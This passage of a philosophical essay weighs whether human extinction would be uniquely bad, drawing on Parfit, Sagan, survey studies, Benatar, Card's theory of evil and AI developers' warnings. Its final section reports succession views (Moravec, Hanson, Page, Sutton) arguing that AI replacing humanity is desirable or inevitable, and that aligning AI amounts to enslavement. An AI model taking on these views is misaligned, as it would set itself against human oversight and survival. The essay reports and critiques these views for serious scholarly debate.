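| From peace to 99 per cent dead | 7.92 billion | Up to 27 billion |
| From 99 to 100 per cent dead | 80 million | About 800 trillion |

Parfit's own reason was that human history may have only just begun. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. He pointed out that two groups could agree with him for different reasons. Some people care about the total amount of happiness. Others think a mere sum of happiness has little value, but that science, art and moral progress matter a great deal and may have much further to go.

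### How Sagan reached 500 trillion

The figure of 10 million years comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped to show that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the planet after a nuclear war. Some people had argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and everyone's death was only a factor of ten or so. Sagan (1983) replied that this ignored everyone who would never be born. If *N* is the number of people alive at any time, *T* the number of years humanity has left and *L* the length of a life, the number of future people is

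$$\frac{N\,T}{L} = \frac{5\text{ billion} \times 10\text{ million}}{100} = 500\text{ trillion}$$

Sagan's total of 500 trillion people over 10 million years, each living 100 years, implies a population of 5 billion, slightly more than the world had at the time. Since 500 trillion is a million times 500 million, he concluded that the stakes were a million times greater in a war that caused extinction than in one that killed hundreds of millions.

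The length of a life affects this figure less than it seems to. If people lived only 50 years, there would be twice as many of them, but the number of years lived would be the same. The figure is proportional to the population, so 8 billion people give 800 trillion in the table.

Most of the uncertainty is in *T*. Sagan took 10 million years as typical of a successful species, but mammal species tend to last more like one million, and ours is already 300,000 years old. A species with nuclear weapons isn't typical either. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent in every century, humanity would last about 100 more centuries on average. That gives 500 billion future people, a thousandth of Sagan's figure. To expect 10 million years, we would need a risk of about one in 100,000 per century. Sagan was writing about the danger of nuclear war, so it is strange to assume a risk that low. The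 risk might fall sharply if we survive the next few centuries, but this is only a hope.

Higher estimates rest on similar assumptions. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest a quadrillion future people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests at least ten times that. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on such large numbers. Even if the risk of extinction were 1 per cent every century, a steady population of 8 billion would give an expected total of about 800 billion future people, many more than the 35 billion deaths and prevented births in the first row of the table.

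But the arithmetic is only a count of people who might exist, and we can't use it to determine whether it would be bad if they never did. Sagan listed other losses from extinction, including culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives.

### People and zebras

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. Participants who gave the expected ranking then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely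 bad".

The researchers gave other participants different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people alive but unable to have children. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage of participants giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. The full samples had 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford.

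| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras killed | 44 | 35 | – |
| People made sterile | 47 | 29 | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Parfit was right about most people. The team also recruited 71 people who considered reducing the risk of such catastrophes the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

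Schubert and his co-authors think that people feel so strongly for human victims that they concentrate on the deaths. People feel less for individual zebras, so more of them notice the loss of the species. This seems plausible, and it suggests that people who compare our extinction with that of *Triceratops* may be picturing billions of people dying in our case but only the loss of a kind of animal in the other, overlooking both the dinosaurs' suffering and humanity's future.

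We can't tell from the answers which difference is greater. People who hear about a wonderful future have a good reason to change their answer, but the reminder of the long term may also have worked partly because people guessed from it what the researchers wanted to hear.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked again a simpler question from the earlier research, whether extinction would be bad at all. In 2019, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said yes. The newer figures were 69 per cent of 185 Americans, 70 per cent of 143 people in China and 66 per cent of another 251 Americans. The drop may mean little, because the 2019 question offered only "bad" and "not bad", while the later one also offered "neither good nor bad", which between 21 and 27 per cent of participants chose.

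This team asked some participants why extinction would be bad, though it did not repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent. The reasons these participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, participants also considered extinction bad even if nobody suffered. So people who focus on the deaths in Parfit's comparison may still believe that extinction would be bad for other reasons.

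### A loss with no one to suffer it

The best argument for an equivalence view is that a loss must be a loss to someone. When a couple decide against a second child, we don't pity the child they might have had, because that child doesn't exist. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality asks us to make people happy but doesn't ask us to create more happy people. If every couple on Earth freely chose to remain childless, humanity would die out over a century or so, and Narveson would see nothing bad in that as long as nobody suffered from it.

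Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. On her reading, a person can reject a principle only because of what it would do to someone. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death, and traumatise people who saw it coming. She accepts only the last two. She rejects the first because a person who never exists has no objection to make, and the second because the end of civilisation is not in itself a burden on anybody.

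Her conclusion is about wrongness, however, and a cosmic evil is something impartially bad. A contractualist could consistently say that if everyone chose not to have children, they would do nothing wrong, but the end of humanity would still be a great pity.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that people can't be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist, and they argue that contractualism doesn't imply it. Parfit suggested that existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her. If so, possible people may have a claim on us. But then every couple who stop at two children would be turning down a third child's claim, and few of us think these couples wrong anyone.

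Misery is a harder problem for equivalence views. If a couple know that any child they conceive this year would live for a few months in constant pain, they have a strong reason to wait, even though nobody will exist who was spared the pain. If a possible child's misery counts against creating her, why doesn't a possible child's happiness count in favor of creating her? Narveson can answer that the miserable child would exist and have a complaint, while the happy child who never exists would not. This explains the difference, but it also implies that ten thousand years of flourishing would be no better than an empty planet, provided that the planet emptied without hurting anyone, which I find very hard to believe.

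The deaths and suffering in a violent extinction could alone make it a cosmic evil, if we set the threshold by comparison with the worst wars and plagues. An engineered virus that killed everyone would kill about 100 times as many people as the Second World War did. Torres says the last generation would also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because nobody could console them by saying that it wasn't the end of the world. The narrator of Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man* survives a plague that kills everyone he knows, and is left to live with the loneliness.

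One way to avoid this is to agree with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies, and also to hold an equivalence view. Someone who did both would find nothing bad in an extinction that was instant, painless and unexpected.

### What being extinct might add

Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. He wanted to maximize total happiness, and a happy life adds to the total whether someone lives it now or in a thousand years. Anyone who thinks their own happy life is good will find it hard to explain why another like it wouldn't be.

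The main objection is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100 units of happiness, would have 1 trillion units between them. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, would have 2 trillion, so Sidgwick's sum favours their world. Parfit refused to accept this and spent years looking for a better theory. But the objection is to adding up happiness in this way, so we can reject the sum and still think that a future full of excellent lives would be better than no future.

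Other philosophers have tried to explain the loss without counting future lives. The German philosopher Hans Jonas started from responsibility. As far as we know, only humans can take responsibility for what they do, so without them there would be no responsibility anywhere. Jonas thought that the existence of such beings was valuable in itself, and that our first duty was to ensure that there would always be some. One objection is that responsibility may be valuable only while there is something to be responsible for. A town needs a fire brigade because its buildings can burn, but if the town vanished, the lack of a fire brigade would be no further misfortune. Defenders of Jonas can reply that animals would still suffer after us and nobody would be left to help them. Ord's argument about moral agents relies on the same point.

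The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live out your normal life but an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. In another example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. He expects that a cancer researcher would lose heart in both cases, and that a novelist or a political reformer might too. He infers that much of what we do has a point only because we assume other people will come after us. He also argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so anyone who values friendship, jokes or singing has a reason to regret their disappearance.

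Scheffler's examples are persuasive about our feelings, but an equivalence theorist can accept all of them, because a researcher who loses heart suffers *now*, while humanity is still going extinct. We also already know that humanity will end some day, because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, yet hardly anyone gives up medicine for that reason. Scheffler's point about wanting valuable things to last better supports the claim that there is a further loss beyond the harm of going extinct, since the loss of music would seem regrettable even to someone who was sure she would never live to see it.

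Johann Frick accepts that nobody has a claim to be brought into existence, but thinks extinction would still be a loss because humanity itself is valuable for its own sake. He points to our language, our sensitivity to moral reasons and our ability to create and enjoy art and science. He argues that the right response to something valuable in this way is to preserve it, much as we would preserve a great painting without feeling obliged to make as many great paintings as possible. His view avoids the repugnant conclusion and explains why the last 80 million deaths in Parfit's comparison could matter so much more than any other 80 million.

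It is hard to say what we are supposed to preserve. If it is the species, Frick needs to explain why a line of descent has value apart from its members, which was also a problem for the value of *Triceratops* as a species. If it is the abilities he lists, another species could have them, and humanity would then be replaceable. A few thousand people on an island would also be enough to keep humanity going, so Frick must appeal to something else to explain why it is better for billions to survive than for thousands.

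### Whether being extinct would be better

Benatar, who disagreed with Kahane about our cosmic importance, thinks it would be better if there were no more people. He argues that if a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good even though she isn't there to enjoy it, while the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

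This explains why we are glad that nobody is in agony on Mars but don't grieve for the happy Martians who might have lived there. It also explains why the couple should avoid having a child who would suffer but needn't have one who would be happy.

Benatar accepts that a life of perfect bliss except for one pinprick would be worse than never existing. Most people will take this as proof that his argument has gone wrong. If the absence of pain can be good with nobody there to benefit, it is puzzling that the absence of pleasure can't be bad with nobody there to miss it. Our feelings about Mars may only show that pain seems more urgent than pleasure. Benatar would have people stop having children, perhaps gradually so that the last generation had some younger people to look after it, but he doesn't recommend killing anyone.

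The philosopher Todd May is less sure. In an essay that appeared as Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he suggests that it would be a tragedy *and* might be a good thing. We wreck ecosystems and cause enormous suffering to animals, above all on factory farms, and he sees no sign that we will stop. We also produce art and science, which would be a real loss. To weigh the two, May asks how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare. He thinks that one would be too many. Unless animals matter hardly at all compared with people, he concludes, our art and science can't justify what we do to them. (He doesn't think this means that people alive today should kill themselves, since they have lives to lose and future people don't.)

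May understates what would be lost by letting art and science stand for everything good about human life. He leaves out friends, children, meals and walks, which most people's lives also contain. His argument about the harm humans do is stronger. People slaughter some 80 billion land animals a year, ten times the human population, and if the animals' suffering matters even moderately, it could outweigh much of the good in human life. But factory farming is less than a century old and might not last another. If humans stopped it, the main part of May's case would disappear, whereas extinction would be permanent.

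Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks whether you should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine living through every experience that an outcome would contain. Crisp says he would refuse if God offered him all the pleasures and pains that will ever occur if the Earth survives. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock. If that is right, letting the asteroid hit would lead to the best outcome. He suggests that we may resist this conclusion because people who haven't been tortured can't imagine it and people who have can't fully remember it.

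Crisp concludes only that extinction *might* be good and deserves more thought. Even so, the claim that no amount of good could outweigh the torture has an awkward consequence. We can imagine a long series of pains running from the torture down to a faint headache, each very slightly milder or shorter than the one before. Enough pleasure can surely outweigh the headache. If nothing could outweigh the torture, then somewhere in the series there would have to be a pain that no amount of good could outweigh, followed by a very slightly lesser pain that enough good could. Extreme pain is more likely to be very hard to outweigh than impossible to outweigh.

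His argument also applies to the Cretaceous. Anyone who would let the asteroid hit today should probably also wish that the Chicxulub asteroid had sterilised the planet, because 66 million years of animal suffering followed.

### Which losses the dinosaurs shared

Extinction harmed the dinosaurs too, and they also lost future generations. In 2021 Charles Marshall and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 adult *T. rex* were alive at any one time and that a generation lasted about 19 years. If the species had survived for another million years, roughly a billion more adults would have lived.

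But other animals lived in their place. Someone who cares only about total happiness should subtract from the loss the happiness of all the mammals and birds that flourished because the dinosaurs had gone. Likewise, if deer and elephants multiplied after our extinction, their happiness would make up for some of ours. Nobody knows how much. Sidgwick's view supports Premise 4 only if animals would eventually replace nearly all the happiness our descendants would have had.

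Dinosaurs had no science, no art and, as far as anyone can tell, no moral agents. The asteroid did interrupt something like projects, since some dinosaurs sat on eggs, but no dinosaur was continuing work that its great-grandparents had begun. The views of Jonas and Frick, and Parfit's idea that art, science and moral progress matter most, therefore imply that human extinction would involve losses that the dinosaurs' extinction did not.

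A defender of Premise 4 might object that these losses only reflect which species dies, which the premise sets aside. The objection is partly fair, because the abilities of people alive at the end belong to *w*, the worth of what dies. But the centuries of discovery that would have followed belong to *c*, because they are part of what the extinction prevents. The aftermath also belongs to *c*, and it may be where the dinosaurs' extinction and ours differ most. Theirs led, after a very long time, to beings who could do mathematics and feel guilty, and ours might never lead to such beings. The critic can reject Premise 3 by counting our abilities in *w*, or Premise 4 by counting the lost future in *c*.

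| View | Is there a loss that the dinosaurs didn't share? | Does it support Premise 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Only people's despair, if they see the end coming | Yes, if people's deaths are no worse than the dinosaurs' were |
| Sidgwick | Only if other animals can't replace the lost happiness | Perhaps |
| Jonas, Frick and Parfit's second group | Yes: responsibility, art, science and moral progress | No, unless similar beings follow us |
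| Scheffler | Yes: everything people value and want to last | No, unless others carry it on |
| Benatar | No, because he doesn't count absent happiness as a loss | Mostly, though a sparser future would be better |
| May | Yes, but the relief for animals might outweigh it | Not as stated |

May's view conflicts with Premise 4 because he thinks human extinction would differ importantly from the dinosaurs' by ending the harm we do. But this difference would make our extinction less bad. The four-premise argument would work just as well if Premise 4 claimed only that the circumstances of human extinction would be no worse than those of the dinosaurs'. Its defenders could adopt this weaker premise, which May's view supports.

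Equivalence views support Premise 4 most clearly, but they also imply that how bad extinction would be depends almost entirely on the deaths themselves. The argument then works only if the deaths of eight billion people would matter no more than those of the animals the asteroid killed. Premise 3 was supposed to establish this, but it already faced problems.

Whatever caused our extinction could also kill other animals. Sagan quotes 40 biologists who judged in 1983 that a large nuclear war would probably cause an extinction at least as severe as the one at the end of the Cretaceous. If they were right, a nuclear war that ended humanity would also cause animals all over the world to freeze and starve, as they did after the asteroid struck.

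## Whether it matters that humans would cause their own extinction

A nuclear war might kill as many animals as the asteroid did, but people would have started it. This is the most obvious difference between the end-Cretaceous extinction and one caused by our own technology, and many people would reject Premise 4 because of it. We can test whether the cause matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose that everyone on Earth dies in the same week, in the same amount of pain, and that the same animals and plants survive. It could happen in four ways:

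- An asteroid hits the Earth, and nobody could have stopped it.
- The same asteroid hits, but a space agency could have deflected it and decided to save the money.
- A company builds a machine that its own engineers have warned might kill everyone, and it does.
- A group of people who hate humanity build the machine in order to kill everyone.

Real asteroids and machines would leave very different worlds behind, but that difference has nothing to do with blame.

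### Four causes and three theories

Consequentialists judge an act by comparing its results with those of the agent's other options. Rights theorists ask whether the act violates anyone's rights. Contractualists ask whether someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. The table shows what a typical defender of each theory would say.

| Cause | Consequentialist | Rights theorist | Contractualist |
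|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid nobody could stop | Bad outcome, no wrong act | No violation | No wrong act |
| Asteroid the agency could deflect | As wrong as killing everyone, if the mission was cheap | Wrong if people have a right to be rescued | Wrong |
| Machine built despite the danger | Wrong if the expected harm was greater than the expected benefit | Wrong without the consent of those at risk | Probably wrong, depending on how we count risks |
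| Deliberate killing | Wrong | Wrong, and the largest violation possible | Wrong |

Consequentialists and many rights theorists disagree about the deflectable asteroid. Consequentialists think killing people is in itself no worse than letting them die, so if the agency's directors knew what would happen, they acted as wrongly as the killers did. Many rights theorists think the right not to be killed is stronger than the right to be rescued. They blame a man who drowns a swimmer more than a man who watches from the bank without throwing a rope. But a lifeguard who only watches is much more to blame than a passer-by, because he took the job, and an agency that exists to look out for asteroids is more like the lifeguard.

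Contractualists compare the strongest objections on each side. NASA's test on Dimorphos cost about 325 million dollars. If deflecting a large asteroid cost a thousand times as much, each person alive would have to pay about 40 dollars, and having to pay that is a very weak objection compared with losing one's life.

The consequentialist verdicts depend on extinction being a bad outcome. A consequentialist who shared Crisp's suspicion that extinction might be the best outcome would have to praise the directors, and also the killers if their method was painless. Rights theorists can condemn the killers whether or not they think a world without people would be bad.

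The machine is harder to judge, because when the company built it nobody knew that it would kill anyone. Suppose the engineers put the risk at 1 per cent and think that ten more years of work would cut it to 0.1 per cent. The machine would also save 5 million lives a year by curing diseases, so waiting would cost 50 million lives. Building it now adds a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, or 72 million expected deaths, so a consequentialist would tell the company to wait. If the risk were only 0.5 per cent to begin with, the extra expected deaths would come to 32 million, and she would tell it to go ahead. (If she also counted the loss of future generations, a far smaller risk would be too high.)

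A rights theorist doesn't think that saving some people entitles a company to gamble with the lives of others. But everyone who drives a car exposes strangers to a small risk of death without asking them, and few rights theorists want to ban driving. The usual reply is that drivers expose one another to similar risks and share the benefits of roads. That reply doesn't apply to a company that exposes eight billion people to a risk that few of them could impose on it in return.

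Contractualists disagree about risk. A fatally ill patient has a strong objection to waiting ten years, since she will almost certainly be dead by then. A healthy child who would otherwise live to 80 has an objection to a 1 per cent risk. The patient's objection looks stronger if we compare their prospects when the company decides. But if we compare what people would actually suffer, a child whom the machine kills loses at least as much as a patient who dies waiting for it, and probably many more years. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that contractualism leaves room for people who would never be born, those people may also have objections.

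### Whether guilt makes the outcome worse

These verdicts are mostly about acts, but Premise 4 is about how bad the event would be from the cosmic standpoint. The same question came up in the example of the family of four who died either in a landslide or in a fire that a man started out of spite. All three theories allow us to say that the man did something terrible and that the landslide was just as bad an event as the fire.

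A rescue case suggests how much worse guilt could make a death. Suppose a helicopter pilot can reach only one of two houses. A landslide is about to bury five people in one, and an arsonist has set fire to the other with four people inside. Nearly everyone thinks the pilot should fly to the five. If they are right, a murder must be less than 25 per cent worse, as an event, than an accidental death, because otherwise the four murders would be at least as bad as the five accidents. Most of us would still send the pilot to the landslide if it threatened 100 people and the fire threatened 99, which lowers the limit to about 1 per cent. If the numbers were equal, some people would choose the fire so that the arsonist didn't get his way, but only as a tie-break.

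If guilt makes each death at most 1 per cent worse, it could make human extinction a cosmic evil only if the extinction would be bad enough to reach about 99 per cent of the threshold, *t*, without it. Nobody can place the threshold that precisely.

The philosopher W. D. Ross would have objected that wickedness is bad in itself. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asked readers to compare two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other of vicious ones, and expected them to think the first was better. He may be right, in which case the people who hate humanity make the universe worse in a way that an asteroid doesn't. But they would do so even if their machine failed to start, because they would be just as wicked. If it works, it adds the deaths, which the asteroid would also cause.

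The nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman went much further than Ross. He wrote that it would be better for everyone on Earth to starve to death in extreme agony than for one person to steal a farthing without excuse. By this standard, the first theft in history was worse than anything the asteroid did, so humans caused a cosmic evil long ago without going extinct.

People also tend to find an avoidable loss harder to bear. Parents whose daughter dies because an ambulance driver took a wrong turn may be tormented for years by how easily she could have lived. Their torment is an additional harm, but it falls on survivors, and extinction leaves none. In the four cases, which assume equal suffering, a culpable cause makes the act wrong but the outcome hardly any worse, so this objection only slightly weakens Premise 4.

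### Whether people would be doing it to themselves

Being to blame for a harm doesn't make it less bad, although some people think extinction would be less bad if humans caused it, because we would have only ourselves to blame. We do think something like this about individuals. A man who smokes for 40 years against his doctor's advice can't complain to anyone when he gets lung cancer, but a barman who never smoked and breathed his customers' smoke for 40 years can. The smoker's choice affects who is to blame, and perhaps who should pay for the treatment, but his cancer is just as painful as the barman's and shortens his life by as much.

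Even the point about blame applies only if the person who takes the risk is the person who suffers, and humanity isn't a single person. If a drunk pilot crashes an airliner, nobody says that the people on board brought it on themselves, although one of them caused the crash. If 100,000 people worked on the most advanced AI systems and their work killed everyone, about 80,000 people would die for each of those workers, and the dead would include some two billion children under 15.

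Some people outside the AI companies share some responsibility, because they buy the companies' products, put their pensions into technology shares and vote for governments that leave the companies alone. But someone who pays 20 dollars a month for help with spreadsheets hasn't agreed to die, just as someone who buys a plane ticket hasn't agreed to a drunk pilot. Most people also can't vote in the countries where the leading companies are based.

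Suppose every country held a referendum, and 70 per cent of adults voted to take the risk. A majority can legitimately set tax rates for everyone, but it's much less clear that a majority can legitimately risk the lives of people who voted no, or of children who had no vote. Humanity would resemble the smoker only if everyone at risk understood the danger and accepted it.

A harsher version of the same thought is that humans would deserve extinction because they have driven many other species extinct. Whatever we think of collective guilt, human extinction would also kill people who had no part in this, such as a two-year-old in Dhaka.

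### Whether other species have ruined themselves

Klotz thinks general intelligence endangers the species that has it because the knowledge that lets a species cure diseases also lets it design worse ones. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz suggests that any generally intelligent species might acquire the means to destroy itself soon after becoming civilised. Horseshoe crabs, by contrast, have never endangered themselves, and neither has the family of *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that can survive intense radiation and a vacuum.

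One species is very little evidence for what intelligence always does. Klotz's further claim, that *only* intelligence does it, seems to be false.

About 2.4 billion years ago, the oxygen that cyanobacteria release as waste began to build up in the air, an episode known as the Great Oxidation. Many other microbes had evolved without oxygen, which damages cells that have no defences against it. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils.

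Cyanobacteria may have endangered themselves too. In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that the oxygen they produced destroyed much of the methane that kept the Earth warm, and that ice then covered most of the planet. This would have badly harmed organisms that live on sunlight. Geologists still argue about the timing, and cyanobacteria survived, so at most they came close to causing their own extinction.

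Biologists have also worked out how a species could succeed in doing so. Kalle Parvinen's *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) reviews models in which a healthy population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to survive. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil*, for example, the microbes make an enzyme that turns dead matter into food. The food spreads to other cells nearby, but each cell pays for its own enzyme by growing less. If a cell spends a share *φ* of its resources on the enzyme, its growth rate is

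$$(1-\varphi)\,G - m$$

where *G* is how fast it could grow on the available food if it made no enzyme, and *m* is the death rate. All the cells share the same food, so *G* is the same for each of them, and a cell that makes less enzyme than its neighbours always grows faster.

Suppose that *φ* is 0.2, *G* is 0.5 per day and *m* is 0.4 per day. Growth is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0, so the population is steady. A mutant that spends only 0.1 grows at 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05, or 5 per cent a day, and its descendants take over. A still more selfish mutant then replaces them. Eventually the cells make too little enzyme to feed themselves, and the population dies out. (In a small population the outcome is less certain, because a selfish mutant may die by chance before it can spread.)

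*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) compares such cases to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by putting another cow on a shared pasture until they ruin it together. Waste products can also cause the ruin, as they did in the Great Oxidation. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism*, some cells gain an advantage by taking up more sugar, though they use it inefficiently and give off lactic acid. With the settings in one simulation, once these cells make up about a tenth of the population, the acid kills cells faster than new ones can grow.

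Most of this evidence comes from models. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that few researchers have looked for evolutionary suicide in real organisms. It cites Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer as an exception. They worked with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells cooperate to form spores when starving, and added strains that formed few spores alone but more than their share in mixed groups. Some of these cheats spread until too few cooperators were left to exploit, and the population collapsed, in some cases to extinction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions milder conflicts in the wild, where traits such as large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants may benefit individuals but make their species more likely to die out.

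So intelligence isn't the only trait that can threaten the species that has it, though it may do so unusually fast. Humans may be unique in being able to see the danger coming. Cyanobacteria couldn't have known what oxygen would do. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut back the gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Klotz thinks that intelligent species create dangers faster than they learn to control them, and one success doesn't prove him wrong. But people who can foresee a danger and stop it are to blame if they carry on causing it.

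### Card's account of evil

The American philosopher Claudia Card made foresight part of her definition of evil. She based her theory on atrocities such as the Holocaust and the My Lai massacre. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Atrocity Paradigm* quotes her 2002 definition, which has three conditions:

- The harm is reasonably foreseeable.
- Someone culpably inflicts it, tolerates it or makes it worse.
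- It deprives other people of what they need for a tolerable life or a decent death, or seriously risks doing so.

Evil in this narrow sense is different from cosmic evil. A single murder can meet all three conditions without being a cosmic evil. An asteroid that sterilised the planet might be a cosmic evil, but it would not be an evil in Card's sense if nobody could have stopped it.

Letting the deflectable asteroid hit meets the definition if the directors had no good reason to allow it, because Card counts tolerating a harm as well as inflicting it. Killing everyone on purpose clearly meets it. The company's conduct may meet it too, even though the company never wanted to hurt anyone. Card told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) that wrongdoing can be "negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference", and that the harm distinguishes evil from ordinary wrongdoing.

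If Card is right, the company's evil might even be as great as the killers'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington suggest that, on Card's theory, the degree of evil depends on the degree of harm, while the degree of wrongdoing does not. The killers would then act more wrongly than the company without doing greater evil. Todd Calder thinks an evildoer must intend serious harm to the victim and be close to the victim or the harm. On his view, a programmer who wrote one part of the machine would be at most complicit in evil.

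Thousands of people would contribute to such a machine, and perhaps none of them would be to blame for the whole result. Card changed her theory partly to deal with cases like this. In *Confronting Evils* (2010), she considers atrocities that groups commit and suffer, and replaces "culpable" with "inexcusable" in her definition of evil. In *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?*, Beit-Arie (2024) applies the newer version to climate change, another harm that many people cause together without wanting to, and concludes that climate change is an evil.

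The company might still have an excuse, such as that a more reckless rival would otherwise have built the machine first. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Confronting Evils* discusses a similar example from Card's book, in which captors enslave prisoners of war because the alternative is to kill them. The reviewer asks whether the enslavement is still an evil by Card's definition, since the captors have a good, if tragic, excuse. Perhaps it isn't, but only if the captors had no other option, such as letting the prisoners go.

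The company's excuse has the same weakness. Its rivals can all make the same excuse, just as every soil microbe does better by making less enzyme whatever its neighbours do. But companies, unlike microbes, can negotiate with one another and ask governments to restrain them all. A company that hasn't seriously tried this can't claim it had no choice.

### Foreseeing and imagining

Several leading AI developers and researchers have warned that AI could be catastrophic. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, though he didn't say that this meant extinction. A month later Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's systems,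 signed a statement that listed extinction among the possible dangers of superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei denied that disaster was inevitable but treated the loss of control over AI as a real risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this emphasis. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing the wrong goals, by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses.

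Foresight doesn't require certainty or agreement. If half the engineers who worked on a bridge thought it had a one in twenty chance of collapsing, the council couldn't excuse opening it by saying that the other half disagreed. But someone who has examined the arguments carefully and sides with Narayanan and Kapoor is less to blame than someone who thinks there is a serious chance of disaster and goes ahead anyway.

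The German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb for much of his life, thought that we can know about a catastrophe without being able to imagine it. An engineer can calculate that a bomb will kill a million people, but he can't picture a million deaths or feel a million times the horror he would feel at one. Anders wrote that ordinary utopians can't make what they imagine, while we can't imagine what we make. This may help to explain how decent people can spend their days building something they think might kill everyone, but it isn't much of an excuse. We expect a surveyor to act on the figure for the load on a school roof's beams, even if he can't picture the roof falling on the children.

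## Whether intelligent machines would make up for the loss

Some people working on AI that might end humanity would be glad for machines to take our place. The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early advocate of this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that parents once passed nearly everything to their offspring through genes, but that humans also pass on culture, which now holds far more information than our genes do. Culture has so far needed human brains, but he thought it would be able to carry on without us once machines could think and build more machines. He called these machines the children of our minds, and later wrote that we should bow out when we can no longer contribute.

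Moravec's comparison of intelligent machines to our children offers limited comfort, because parents die whether or not they have children, whereas the machines in his story might cause human extinction.

Robin Hanson, who coined the term "Great Filter", takes the comparison further in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He complains that people who insist on totally "aligned" AI, which would reliably want what its makers want, want permanently enslaved minds. But parents shape their children's values too, and people don't think that teaching a child not to kill enslaves her.

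Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. In May 2026 a Vox report, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, described a symposium for people with similar views. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they didn't necessarily agree with those views.

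Most public disagreement about AI and extinction is about what AI will do and how. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over these questions and seldom over whether extinction would be bad.

### Sutton's four steps

The most eminent defender of succession is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. He argued at a Toronto event in 2023 that we may one day find it desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?* In a talk he recorded for a Shanghai conference the same year, he said that we should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI but not fear it. He gave a fuller argument in a 2025 interview with Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

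- No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable.

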